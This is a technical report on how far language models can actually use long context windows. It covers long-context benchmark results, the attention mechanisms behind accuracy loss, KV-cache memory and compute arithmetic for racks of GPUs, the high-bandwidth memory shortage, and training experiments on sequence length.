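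Claude's scores, by contrast, fell. Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, scored 32.2 percent at a million tokens, less than half the score of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. At 256,000 tokens, the score fell from 91.9 to 59.2 percent, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Over the same period, Claude's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 80.8 to 87.6 percent. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi attributes Opus 4.6's high long-context score to reasoning at very great length, which Opus 4.7 does not support. This fits Epoch AI's data, in which letting models reason multiplied the 80% length several times.

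In a post reproduced on Telegram, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that the company had been phasing out MRCR because it stacks up distractors to trick the model, which is not how people use long inputs. He added that Opus 4.7 did very well on long programming tasks in internal use. Dropping the test just after Opus 4.7's score collapsed invites suspicion, but other results give Cherny some support. On two tests of long web searches, Opus 4.7 scored only about two and four points lower than Opus 4.6, compared with 46 points lower on MRCR. This suggests that MRCR is a poor guide to how well a model handles practical work.

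OpenAI's comparison table has no MRCR scores for the Claude and Gemini models it lists. Context Arena tested Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting, and the site's creator, Uzar (2026), reported that the model ranked second for overall accuracy on inputs up to 128,000 tokens. This suggests that Claude recovered at moderate lengths, but the result doesn't cover inputs of a million tokens.

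### Results on multi-step tasks

Anthropic's preferred replacement, GraphWalks, requires more than finding a passage. The input describes a network of linked nodes with meaningless names. One task is to name a given node's parents, the nodes that link directly to it. The other, breadth-first search, is to start at one node and follow links outward step by step. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it found.

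Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, scored 97.5 on the parents task and 79.4 on breadth-first search at a million tokens, according to Agentpedia. At 256,000 tokens it scored 91.1 on the search. The two tasks use the same kind of input and differ only in the number of steps. With 80 as the standard, the model can use its whole window for the parents task, but its usable length for the search is between 256,000 and a million tokens.

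Claude models improved steadily on GraphWalks, the harder task, during the months when MRCR showed a collapse. Opus 4.7 scored 58.6 on breadth-first search in inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, thezvi reports. Opus 4.8 scored 68.1 at a million, and Hacker News' *System Card*, a reader discussion of Anthropic's document, lists 74.3 for Mythos Preview. GraphWalks may understate the models' tolerance for length, because a longer input describes a larger network, which would be harder to search even for a model that never lost track of anything.

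Tasks that draw on the whole text may be even harder. AI Central reports that on HELMET, a set of tests from Princeton University, most models get worse at summarising beyond 32,000 tokens. Summarising doesn't depend on retrieving a single passage, so a high MRCR score is weak evidence of how well a model can do it.

### Why accuracy falls as the input grows

To isolate the effect of length, a study has to lengthen the input without making the question harder. Hong and colleagues tested 18 models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, keeping the question and the needle the same and changing only the amount of text around them. They used eight input lengths and placed the needle in eleven positions. Their employer, Chroma, sells software that retrieves relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything, and it benefits if customers distrust long inputs. However,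 Chroma published the code, so others can repeat the tests.

Accuracy fell with length in every experiment, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question. The better models answered these harder questions well in short inputs, so the difficulty of the questions alone does not explain the drop. The needle's position made no notable difference, although AI Central repeats the common view that models neglect the middle of a long text.

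Hong and colleagues also added distractors. In one test, models had to find the best writing advice that the writer had received from a college classmate, and the needle was the advice to write every week. One distractor was a professor's advice, and another was the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the input got longer. When they failed, Claude models tended to say that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently.

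Liu separated the effect of length from the effect of competing content more strictly, but in five much smaller open models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about that code. Liu kept the total length the same and surrounded the statement with either neutral filler, such as random words or numbers, or statements of the same form about the river and other things.

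Neutral filler had almost no effect on accuracy. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model that Liu tested most fully at long lengths, accuracy stayed between 96 and 100 percent up to 32,000 tokens. With competing statements, it fell to between 11 and 21 percent. The drop came mainly from statements that gave the river a different code. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were 97 to 100 percent accurate without any such statements and 25 to 52 percent accurate with at least one. Statements about the codes of other things made very little difference.

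This result explains less about failures on long inputs than it seems to, because some of the measured loss comes from questions with no right answer. If a text gives the river two codes and doesn't mark either as correct, even a perfect reader could only guess. At 32,000 tokens, the competing inputs contained about 50 rival codes on average. The distractors in Chroma's study don't have this flaw, since a careful reader can tell a professor from a classmate, and they also lowered accuracy. Liu also cites earlier research in which a text repeatedly changes a value and the model has to give the latest one. That task has a clear answer, but accuracy still fell towards zero as the updates accumulated.

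That case resembles the history of a programming agent, which may contain ten versions of one file and the test results for each. The agent needs the latest version but might confuse it with the nine older ones. Such a history could be harder to use than a novel of the same length.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether length alone does harm. The models Chroma tested got worse even without distractors, while most of those Liu tested were unaffected by filler. The difference is probably due to the test material. Liu's question repeats the exact wording of the statement to be found, and the random numbers around it look nothing like it. Chroma's researchers wrote needles on common themes of the surrounding essays, so the essays themselves acted as weak distractors. Liu's results also cover only retrieval and stop at 32,000 tokens, a small fraction of the windows now on sale. In a separate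 check with multiple-choice exam questions, adding blank space lowered a model's accuracy from 59 to 36 percent at about 4,000 tokens, so some kinds of padding do harm by themselves.

The mechanism behind both results lies in how attention divides its weight. The model converts the match scores of all earlier tokens into shares that add up to one. In the simplest case, where one relevant token beats *N* others by the same margin *m*, its share is:

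share = 1 ÷ (1 + N × e^(−m))

A few near copies with almost the same score can take most of the weight, even among thousands of poorly matching tokens. Liu measured this share directly and found that it explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in the models' losses on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, while the logarithm of the length explained 2 to 8 percent. Liu did not alter the attention to see whether the answers changed, so this is a correlation, though the formula predicts it.

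By the same formula, keeping half of the weight on the relevant token requires a margin equal to the natural logarithm of *N*, which is 6.9 for a thousand other tokens, 13.8 for a million and 16.1 for ten million. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call this effect softmax crowding and list it as one reason why usable length stays far below the stated window. Their other two reasons are that models get little training on the late positions in a long window, because few training texts are long enough to reach them, and that the encoding of position becomes less informative over large distances.

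Crowding sets no fixed ceiling, though Mohsin and colleagues present it as one of the basic limits. The required margin rises slowly, and going from one million tokens to ten million adds only 2.3 to it. The MRCR scores of September 2026 also show that models can learn to separate close rivals at a million tokens. Ten months earlier, the paper had described windows of 128,000 tokens as mostly out of practical reach.

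### How far usable length has caught up

If models must score 80 percent on eight-needle MRCR, usable length rose from about 8,000 tokens in June 2025 to about a million in September 2026, a 125-fold increase in fifteen months, or nearly 50-fold a year. Over the same period, OpenAI's flagship window grew about fivefold and Google's did not grow. The estimate of usable length is rough because it compares results from two different testers, and the later result comes from a second version of the test, but even a large error would leave usable length growing much faster than the windows. The estimate may also be too low, since GPT-6 Astra still scored far above 80 percent at the limit of its window.

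The best models can very probably use their full stated windows to find a particular passage. The evidence for this is good for GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3, though both makers ran the tests themselves, and thin for the current Claude and Gemini models. On tasks in which each step depends on the last, the best Claude result is just under 80 at a million tokens, so some gap remains between stated and usable length. There is no comparable score for the work for which customers might want much longer windows, such as keeping track of a project over several months.

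None of this extends to the record window of ten million tokens. Llama 4 Scout fell short of the 80 percent standard within a few hundred tokens, and AI Central reports that independent tests suggest its recall gets worse beyond a million. Models can now use the flagship window of about a million tokens, but most of the record window has yet to prove useful.

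## Calculations of the memory and computing cost of longer windows

A model needs computation to read a long input and memory to hold the input's KV cache. In Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, the cache for a million tokens would take about 328 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model itself. At 100 million tokens it would take 33 terabytes, more than the total fast memory on the chips in NVIDIA's current 72-chip rack. Newer designs need several times less memory. The memory requirement therefore makes very long windows expensive, and a worldwide memory shortage limits how many people can have them, but neither sets a maximum length.

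### The KV cache of Llama 3.1 70B

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own attention. Within a layer, attention runs in several parallel parts called heads, which can look for different things in the text. The cache holds keys and values for every token in every layer, so its size per token is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

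The 2 is for the key and the value, and the head size is how many numbers each contains. Raschka gives the same formula, multiplied by the number of tokens and the number of requests the chips are serving at once.

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and it normally stores each number in two bytes:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

A token is about four bytes of plain text, so the cache is roughly 80,000 times the size of the text it represents. *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, at 100,000 tokens, would need a 33-gigabyte cache.

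The model's window is 128,000 tokens, and its cache takes 42 gigabytes at that length. With the same design, the cache would take 328 gigabytes at one million tokens, 3.3 terabytes at ten million and 33 terabytes at 100 million. The 70 billion weights take about 141 gigabytes. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the designs of their models.

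### How many users fit in a rack

The KV cache normally sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Large AI companies run their models on racks, cabinets in which dozens of graphics processing units (GPUs) work as one machine. NVIDIA, the largest GPU maker, has sold three generations of a 72-GPU rack. According to NVIDIA, the GB200 has 13.4 terabytes of HBM, the GB300 has 20, and the current Vera Rubin has 20.7.

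The memory capacity of the successor, a rack called Kyber with 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, is less certain. NVIDIA showed the GPU with a terabyte of memory, which would give the rack 144 terabytes (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU*). In August 2026, the same outlet relayed a report that NVIDIA was testing versions with only 192 or 256 gigabytes because it feared it could not buy enough memory (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra as memory shortage*). The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the rack in 2028 instead of 2027 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*), but NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that its roadmap was intact.

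The table shows how many users each rack could serve at once with Llama 3.1 70B if every user had filled a window of the given length. In this calculation, each rack holds one copy of the weights and uses the rest of its memory for caches. Running the model also takes working memory, so the real numbers would be lower.

| Rack | HBM | 128,000 tokens | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
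| GB200 | 13.4 TB | 320 | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| GB300 | 20 TB | 470 | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Vera Rubin | 20.7 TB | 490 | 62 | 6 | 0 |
| Kyber, 192 GB per GPU | 27.6 TB | 660 | 83 | 8 | 0 |
| Kyber, 256 GB per GPU | 36.9 TB | 880 | 112 | 11 | 1 |
| Kyber, 1 TB per GPU | 144 TB | 3,400 | 440 | 43 | 4 |

Memory capacity grew by less than 4 percent between the GB300 and Vera Rubin. If Kyber has 192 gigabytes per GPU, it will hold only a third more than Vera Rubin, despite having twice as many GPUs. At this rate, hardware alone would take a long time to extend windows from one million tokens to ten million.

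Memory speed has improved much more. A model has to read through the cache for every token it writes, so the rate at which chips can read memory limits how fast it answers. The GB300 rack can read up to 576 terabytes a second and the Vera Rubin rack 1,400. Reading all the high-bandwidth memory once takes about 35 milliseconds on the GB300 and 15 on Vera Rubin. If the memory were full of million-token caches, the GB300 could therefore write at most about 29 tokens a second for each user, and Vera Rubin 68.

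The part of a cache that doesn't fit can be stored in the ordinary memory attached to the rack's central processors. This memory grew from 17 terabytes in the GB300 to 54 in Vera Rubin, which brings the newer rack's total to 75 terabytes, according to an NVIDIA datasheet. That is enough for two users with 100 million tokens each, but the links between the two kinds of memory carry only 65 terabytes a second. Even with a single user, the rack would have to fetch about 12 terabytes over these links for every new token, which takes nearly a fifth of a second. The model would write about five tokens a second, roughly the speed at which people read, and that one user would occupy the entire rack.

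### The computation needed to read the input

Before a model can write anything, it has to process the whole input, a step called prefill. Outside attention, the work per token is the same at any input length. Each of the 70 billion weights takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of about 140 billion operations.

Attention adds work for every earlier token. In each head, comparing a query with a key takes 128 multiplications and 128 additions, and mixing in the value takes as many again, which makes 512 operations. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 query heads in each of its 80 layers, so one comparison between two tokens costs 512 × 64 × 80, or about 2.6 million operations. On average a token has half of the input before it:

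attention per token = 1.31 million × input length

Attention and the rest of the network take equal amounts of computation at a length of 140 billion ÷ 1.31 million, or about 107,000 tokens. Below that length, attention takes less. At a million tokens it takes about nine times as much computation as the rest of the network, and at 100 million more than 900 times as much.

| Input length | KV cache | Attention relative to the rest | Prefill on a full Vera Rubin rack |
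|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 42 GB | 1.2 times | 0.03 seconds |
| 1 million | 328 GB | 9.4 times | 1.2 seconds |
| 10 million | 3.3 TB | 94 times | 1.8 minutes |
| 100 million | 33 TB | 940 times | 2.9 hours |

The times are for a rack that runs at its peak speed for 8-bit numbers, 1.26 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and handles no other user's requests. Real systems run well below their peak speed, so these are minimum times.

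With dense attention, in which each token attends to all earlier ones, making a long input ten times longer takes ten times the memory but almost a hundred times the computation. Computation therefore becomes the greater obstacle somewhere beyond ten million tokens. A user may accept a two-minute wait for the first word, but is less likely to accept a three-hour wait that ties up a whole rack.

This matters less if the user can reuse the work. A law firm that asks 500 questions about one archive needs to prefill it only once if the operator keeps the cache, but the cache then takes up memory between questions. An agent that builds up its history gradually avoids the three-hour wait because it processes each new piece of text as it arrives, but it must still compare each new token with all the earlier ones. At 100 million tokens, these comparisons take about 260 trillion operations for every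 additional token, nearly 1,900 times as many as the rest of the network.

### How much each remedy saves

Engineers have made changes to reduce nearly every factor in these formulas. The next table shows the effect of each change on its own for Llama 3.1 70B with an input of a million tokens.

| Design | KV cache | Attention relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| As released, 8 key-value heads | 328 GB | 9.4 times |
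| 64 key-value heads, one per query head | 2.6 TB | 9.4 times |
| Compressed cache, 576 numbers per layer | 92 GB | at least 9.4 times |
| 8-bit numbers | 164 GB | 9.4 times |
| 4-bit numbers | 82 GB | 9.4 times |
| Sliding windows in five of every six layers | 55 GB | 1.6 times |
| Recurrent layers in three of every four | 82 GB | 2.3 times |
| Sparse attention, 2,048 tokens per query | 328 GB | 0.04 times, plus selection |

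Llama 3.1 already reduces the size of the cache with grouped-query attention. In the original transformer, every query head has its own keys and values. Llama's 64 query heads share eight sets, which makes the cache eight times smaller. As Raschka notes, every layer can still attend to the whole text. However, the heads in a group use the same keys, which limits how much they can specialise. Using a single shared set would shrink the cache to 41 gigabytes, but with a greater risk to quality.

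Compression goes further. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a method called multi-head latent attention, which stores one short list of numbers per token and layer and reconstructs the keys and values of all heads from it. The reconstruction adds computation, so this remedy saves memory at the expense of arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, stores 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers:

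61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

With DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache, a million tokens would take 70 gigabytes and 100 million about 7 terabytes. That is less than a quarter of what Llama 3.1 70B needs, although DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times as many weights and came out only five months later. The high-bandwidth memory of a Vera Rubin rack could hold the caches of two users with 100 million tokens each, but it could not hold even one with Llama's design. Users would still have to wait for prefill, because compression does not reduce the number of comparisons between tokens.

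The cache can also be shrunk by storing each number in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the cache, and going to 4 halves it again. Rounding makes the keys less exact, which could matter most when the model has to distinguish two nearly identical passages. Long inputs also cause the most errors in these cases. The savings are limited because a number can hold little information below two or three bits.

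Sliding windows save both memory and computation. In a layer with a sliding window, each token attends only to the most recent tokens, perhaps a thousand, and the layer deletes older entries from its cache. If five of every six layers work this way, only the sixth has to store the whole text. But most layers then lose direct access to older text, so information from page 3 can reach page 90 only through the few layers that still attend to the whole text.

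Recurrent hybrids make a similar trade. A recurrent layer keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so its memory does not grow. But a fixed amount of memory can't hold an unlimited amount of text exactly, so designers keep some full attention layers for precise recall. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from 2026, alternates the two kinds of layer. According to Latent Space, a programming model built on it has a window of 262,144 tokens, extendable beyond a million, and people run it on home computers.

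Sparse attention lets each token consult only part of the earlier text, which the model selects by content. If each token consults 2,048 others, attention itself takes very little computation, even at a million tokens. The difficulty is finding the right 2,048 without comparing each token with all the earlier ones. DeepSeek's version selects them with a lightweight component called an indexer, but this still scores every earlier token, so its computation also grows with the square of the length. Latent Space reports that a method called IndexCache, which reuses one layer's selection in other layers, removed three quarters of the indexers in a test model. At 200,000 tokens, this made prefill 1.8 times as fast and generation 1.5 times as fast. On the much larger GLM-5, the overall speedup was about 1.2 times.

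Sparse attention does not shrink the cache, because a later query might need any token, but it does allow the cache to be kept in ordinary memory. At 100 million tokens, a model with Llama's design would read 33 terabytes of cache for each new token with dense attention, but only 0.7 gigabytes if each query uses 2,048 tokens. Ordinary memory is fast enough for that, even over the slower links.

Most of these savings multiply. Using sliding windows in five of six layers and 8-bit numbers would cut Llama's cache twelvefold, to 27 gigabytes at a million tokens and 2.7 terabytes at 100 million. Seven users with 100 million tokens each would then fit in a Vera Rubin rack. However, each saving that discards or blurs information makes it less certain that the model would still find what it needs in so much text.

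### SubQ Savant as a test of cheap attention

The most ambitious product of this kind is SubQ Savant, which the start-up Subquadratic released on 2 December 2026. It has a window of four million tokens, four times that of the flagship models. All the figures come from the company's own *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026).

Savant uses sparse attention in which the computation needed to choose what to attend to also grows only in proportion to length. Subquadratic trained the model this way from the start, on inputs of several million tokens, instead of making a finished dense model sparse. It reports that at four million tokens, an attention layer needs 575 times less computation during prefill than a dense one. Its chart shows a ratio of 23 at 128,000 tokens and 114 at a million, so the advantage grows roughly in proportion to length.

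The 575-fold reduction applies only to the attention layers. In a model shaped like Llama 3.1 70B, attention at four million tokens takes 37 times as much computation as the rest of the network. Cutting it 575-fold would reduce total prefill computation about 36-fold, because the rest of the network still has to process every token. At a million tokens, cutting attention 114-fold would reduce the total less than tenfold.

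Savant's response times fit the claim that its computation grows linearly with input length. The first token arrives after 10.28 seconds for a million-token input and after 45 seconds for four million tokens, which is 4.4 times as long for four times the text. In a Llama-shaped model with dense attention, the wait would grow nearly fifteenfold.

The 45 seconds alone are weak evidence about cost, since a company can get more speed by using more chips. A full Vera Rubin rack at peak speed could prefill four million tokens with Llama's dense attention in about 17 seconds. The price is better evidence. Subquadratic charges $0.10 per million input tokens, a twentieth of Claude Sonnet 5.5's price, so filling the whole window costs 40 cents. At that price, a rack that took 17 seconds to fill the window with a dense model would bring in about $84 an hour, or little more than a dollar per GPU, which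 would probably not pay for the hardware. Either the attention needs much less computation, or the model has far fewer than 70 billion weights, or the company is selling below cost to attract customers. More than one of these may be true.

Savant's benchmark scores suggest that it is capable, though somewhat below the best models, so sparse attention evidently does not prevent a model from reasoning well. On AA-LCR, which asks questions that draw on several documents, Savant scored 84.5 percent, against 82.2 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 84.2 for GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. Savant trailed Sonnet on the programming test DeepSWE (66.4 to 71.0) and on a set of financial tasks (52.2 to 64.8).

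The evidence for the longest inputs is thinner. Savant scored 92.6 percent at four million tokens on RULER, a set of 13 retrieval and aggregation tasks that is easier than the tests on which recent models differ most. The company's table has no score on eight-needle MRCR, which would be the natural test of sparse attention, because selecting 2,000 tokens out of four million is hardest when many of them look alike. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ* does report MRCR for an earlier model. The research version scored 83, but the version on sale scored 65.9 when a third party checked it, below GPT-5.5's 74. The research version also handled inputs of up to 12 million tokens, three times what the company now sells. Savant could have a similar gap between its research results and the product on sale.

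### The argument from the memory shortage

The argument that memory will keep context windows at their current size rests more on supply than on design. In March 2026 the newsletter Latent Space argued that the world lacks the high-bandwidth memory, and even the ordinary memory, for much longer inputs, and bet that windows would stay near a million tokens. On this view, software engineers cannot get around the limit because the chips do not exist. The semiconductor analyst Doug O'Laughlin, a guest on the newsletter's podcast, largely agreed, but expected supply to increase eventually. He suggested that until then, companies might give free users tiny windows and sell million-token windows as a luxury.

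The shortage has worsened since then. In October, Ganglani (2026) reported in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK hynix, the second-largest memory maker, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Its chief executive had said in July that 2027 would be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). The company told investors that it had in effect sold all the memory it would make through 2029, and that customers wanted more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory as it could supply (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, iNews24). SK hynix profits from the belief that memory is scarce, so its forecasts deserve some caution. But it has signed long-term contracts with 14 customers for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and buyers rarely sign such contracts when they expect memory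 to become plentiful.

TrendForce expects the average price of high-bandwidth memory to rise 121 percent in 2027 (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). A 36-gigabyte stack of the newest type, HBM4, could go from $600 to $1,300, or from about $17 to $36 per gigabyte (Hart, 2026, *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*). Samsung's quote for next year is similar, at $4 to $5 per gigabit, or $32 to $40 per gigabyte (信報財經新聞, *三星新一代HBM4報價 較現行旗艦晶片高逾2倍*).

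At $36 per gigabyte, the memory for a full million-token cache in Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $11,800, and the memory for 100 million tokens would cost nearly $1.2 million. Many users can share the same memory, but only one at a time.

Chip makers are responding by considering GPUs with less memory, using stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve. TrendForce expects the smaller stacks to cost 10 to 20 percent more per gigabyte, but they would let the same supply of memory go into more GPUs. SK hynix cited the change as proof of how far demand exceeds supply. Each GPU and rack would hold less memory, which is bad for long windows, but the harm would be limited because the total supply would stay the same and an operator could spread one cache over more GPUs.

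Factories cannot easily make up the difference. Producing one bit of high-bandwidth memory means giving up three bits of ordinary memory, according to AI Central's *The Context Window*, so moving caches from one kind to the other does not avoid the shortage. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK hynix expects the industry to be able to meet about 25 percent more demand in 2027 for DRAM, the type of memory that includes both kinds. If supply kept growing at that rate, it would double in about three years and grow tenfold in about ten. If nothing else changed, giving today's users ten-million-token windows would take until the late 2030s.

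### Whether algorithms can outrun supply

Llama 3.1 70B's cache is nearly five times as large as that of DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later. That reduction equals about seven years of supply growth at 25 percent a year. It also outweighs the expected rise in prices. A million-token cache for DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $2,500 at the 2027 price, less than half of what the Llama cache costs at the 2026 price. Adding 8-bit storage or sliding windows would save the equivalent of several more years of supply growth.

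This reply has two weaknesses. First, the large savings come mostly from one-time changes. A company that has compressed its cache and reduced its precision can't do so again, whereas the memory makers will keep building factories. Second, a comparison between two models shows what a design change can achieve, not how fast the whole industry improves. The leading laboratories may have made similar changes years ago, in which case their current windows already include the benefit.

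The other weakness is that companies don't have to use the memory they save for longer windows. With a cache one-fifth the size, a rack can serve five times as many users at the same length, or the same number of users at five times the length. Google has kept its flagship window at about a million tokens since early 2025, while published designs have needed less and less memory per token. If Google's models also came to need less memory, Google used the savings for something else, such as lower costs or more simultaneous users. That choice makes sense during a memory shortage, when memory that holds one customer's history is unavailable to other customers.

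Memory makers expect part of the KV cache to move to flash storage, the cheaper and slower type of memory used in phones and memory cards. SK hynix sees the rapid growth of KV caches as a new market for flash and is developing products for it, 권 and 박 report. Combined with sparse attention, which reads only a little of the cache at a time, flash could hold most of a long history in place of high-bandwidth memory, which is in the shortest supply. A model with dense attention would become extremely slow if it used flash this way.

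### A price, not a fixed limit

Google built a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window before any of the racks in the table were on sale, but chose not to release it. That decision shows how cost can limit the length of a window before engineering does. The memory needed for the longer window probably contributed to making it a poor product.

Bank of America and UBS estimated in August 2026 that a Kyber rack with 124 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory would cost $41.6 million, as 中华网's *英伟达Kyber机柜显露真容* (2026) reported. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is nearly $1,200 an hour. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rack could hold about 380 full caches of a million tokens at about $3 an hour each, 37 caches of ten million tokens at $32 each, or three of 100 million at about $400 each. DeepSeek-V3's cache is smaller, so the rack could hold 17 of 100 million tokens at about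 $70 an hour each. These rough figures exclude electricity, staff, profit and the cost of the long prefill.

At $70 or even $400 an hour, a window of 100 million tokens would be too expensive for a chatbot, but a bank or drug company with a valuable enough task could afford it. In the same estimate, the high-bandwidth memory costs about $2.5 million, only 6 percent of the cost of the rack. Doubling the memory's price would raise the cost of long windows only slightly, so the quantity available matters more than the price per gigabyte.

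Hardware supply sets something close to a limit on how many people can use such windows at the same time in any given year. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs and 12,000 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory. With Llama's design, it could hold about 36,000 full windows of a million tokens, but only about 360 of 100 million. No plausible growth in supply before 2030 would bring 100-million-token windows to a mass market, but a cache a tenth the size and sparse attention might.

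At some length, though, dense attention, which compares every token with every other, becomes impractical whatever the budget. Epoch AI has considered a hypothetical window of ten billion tokens, enough for eight months of screen recordings. With Llama 3.1 70B, the cache would fill the high-bandwidth memory of about 160 Vera Rubin racks, and prefill would take one rack more than three years at peak speed. Developers would have to abandon dense attention long before then. Between one million and perhaps a hundred million tokens, the physical limits are loose enough that window length depends on whether the extra text improves the model's work and whether customers will pay for it.

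## Training experiments on whether longer contexts help or harm a model

In experiments published in August 2026, small language models performed best when trained on text sequences of moderate length, and longer sequences made them worse at short tasks. The result probably matters less for today's large models, which are trained mostly on short sequences, with long ones added only near the end. Natural documents of a million tokens are rare, but several companies have trained models at that length, partly on long data they made themselves. Time may limit training more than data does, because a model trained on week-long tasks can complete only about 50 rounds of training a year.

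### How models learn to read long inputs

During training, a model reads text in sequences of a fixed length. Attention takes more computation per token on longer sequences, so developers do most of the training on short ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its million-token models, describes this approach. The models trained on 32 to 33 trillion tokens, starting with sequences of about 4,000 tokens and moving to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million.

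The long-context stage of training can be very small. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that Soofi S, an open German-English model, was trained on about 26.7 trillion tokens, only 0.1 trillion of them in million-token sequences. NVIDIA used 33 billion tokens for the corresponding stage of its model, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Other developers have used far more tokens to reach much shorter lengths. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) reports using 600 billion tokens for an extension to 32,000 tokens.

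A small share of the tokens can still take a large share of the computation. In a model shaped like Llama 3.1 70B with dense attention, using 0.4 percent of the training tokens in million-token sequences, as Soofi S did, would add about 4 percent to the training computation. With ten-million-token sequences, the same share would add more than a third. With 100 million, the long-sequence stage would take over three times as much computation as all the other training. Training computation therefore doesn't explain why flagship windows stay near a million tokens, but it would become a serious obstacle well before 100 million unless the model used sparse attention.

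### The supply of long documents

Most text on the web is short. *NExtLong* (2025) reports that 99.2 percent of eight million documents sampled from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, had at most 8,192 tokens. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reports a median document length of 244 tokens in a web collection and 77,297 in a book collection. Books have nearly disappeared from open training data. They made up about 15 percent of The Pile, a widely used collection from 2020, but 0.2 percent of Dolma in 2024, and Dolma's successor, Dolma 3, has no book source.

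Dolma 3 does include scientific PDFs, which supplied the long documents for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives their lengths:

| Document length in tokens | Documents | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 1,050,000 | 96 billion |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 342,000 | 61 billion |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 97,100 | 35 billion |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 30,200 | 22 billion |
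| Over 1 million | 12,200 | 27 billion |

Each time the length doubles, the number of documents falls to about a third. If that decline continued, only a few hundred PDFs would exceed ten million tokens. The documents over a million tokens hold nearly enough text for a long-context training stage as small as NVIDIA's, but only about a quarter of the text required for Soofi S's.

The shortage of long documents that academic researchers describe is partly a shortage of public data, because large companies have more such documents. In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues at Tencent (2026) found three million documents of at least 128,000 tokens in a quarter of the company's training collection, totaling at least 380 billion tokens excluding code. SlimPajama, an open collection of 627 billion tokens, has only 98,097 documents of that length, two thirds of them books, according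 to *M+* (2025).

A long document can still teach a model little about distant connections. In a million-token directory, for example, no entry helps to predict another. Jia and colleagues therefore looked for documents in which distant text helps to predict later text. They had a scoring model predict each token twice, once with a long stretch of preceding text and once with a short one. They kept documents in which more than 5 percent of the tokens became much easier to predict with the long stretch.

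They then trained copies of a three-billion-parameter model on six billion tokens each. Training on the selected documents instead of randomly chosen long ones raised the average score on HELMET from 51.1 to 55.6 and on RULER from 78.0 to 81.3. The gain came mostly on tasks that involve finding information, a skill the best models have already largely mastered. Accuracy on HELMET's recall tasks at 128,000 tokens rose from 63 to 84 percent, but scores did not consistently improve on tasks that required combining information or tracking changing values.

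### The August 2026 experiments

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, tested whether longer training sequences would keep improving a model if long documents were plentiful. They trained models of 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters on Project Gutenberg books of at least 65,536 tokens, so a longer window contained more of the same book instead of pieces of several.

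For every model size, the researchers trained versions with seven context windows, doubling from 512 to 32,768 tokens. They kept the text and the number of training steps the same. Each model processed 10 billion tokens, in four passes over 2.5 billion.

At all four model sizes, performance rose at first as the window grew, then fell. It peaked near 2,048 tokens on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tests, and on multiple-choice questions answered without any documents. On language modelling, the prediction of the next token in ordinary text, it peaked at about 8,192 tokens. The long-window versions did worse despite using more computing time. The largest model needed about 36 GPU-hours with a 512-token window and 118 with the longest.

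Uzunoglu and colleagues' explanation is that abundant context makes a model worse at storing facts in its weights. Suppose a history book gives the date of a treaty on page 2 and repeats it on page 40. A model that sees both pages can copy the date, while a model that sees only page 40 has to remember it. The second model therefore gets more practice at storing facts, which helps it answer questions that come without a document.

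A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers filled long windows with 512-token pieces from different books, which left no useful distant text to copy from. The prediction error then stayed almost the same at every window length, so length by itself neither helped nor harmed the models. They ran this control only on the two smallest models.

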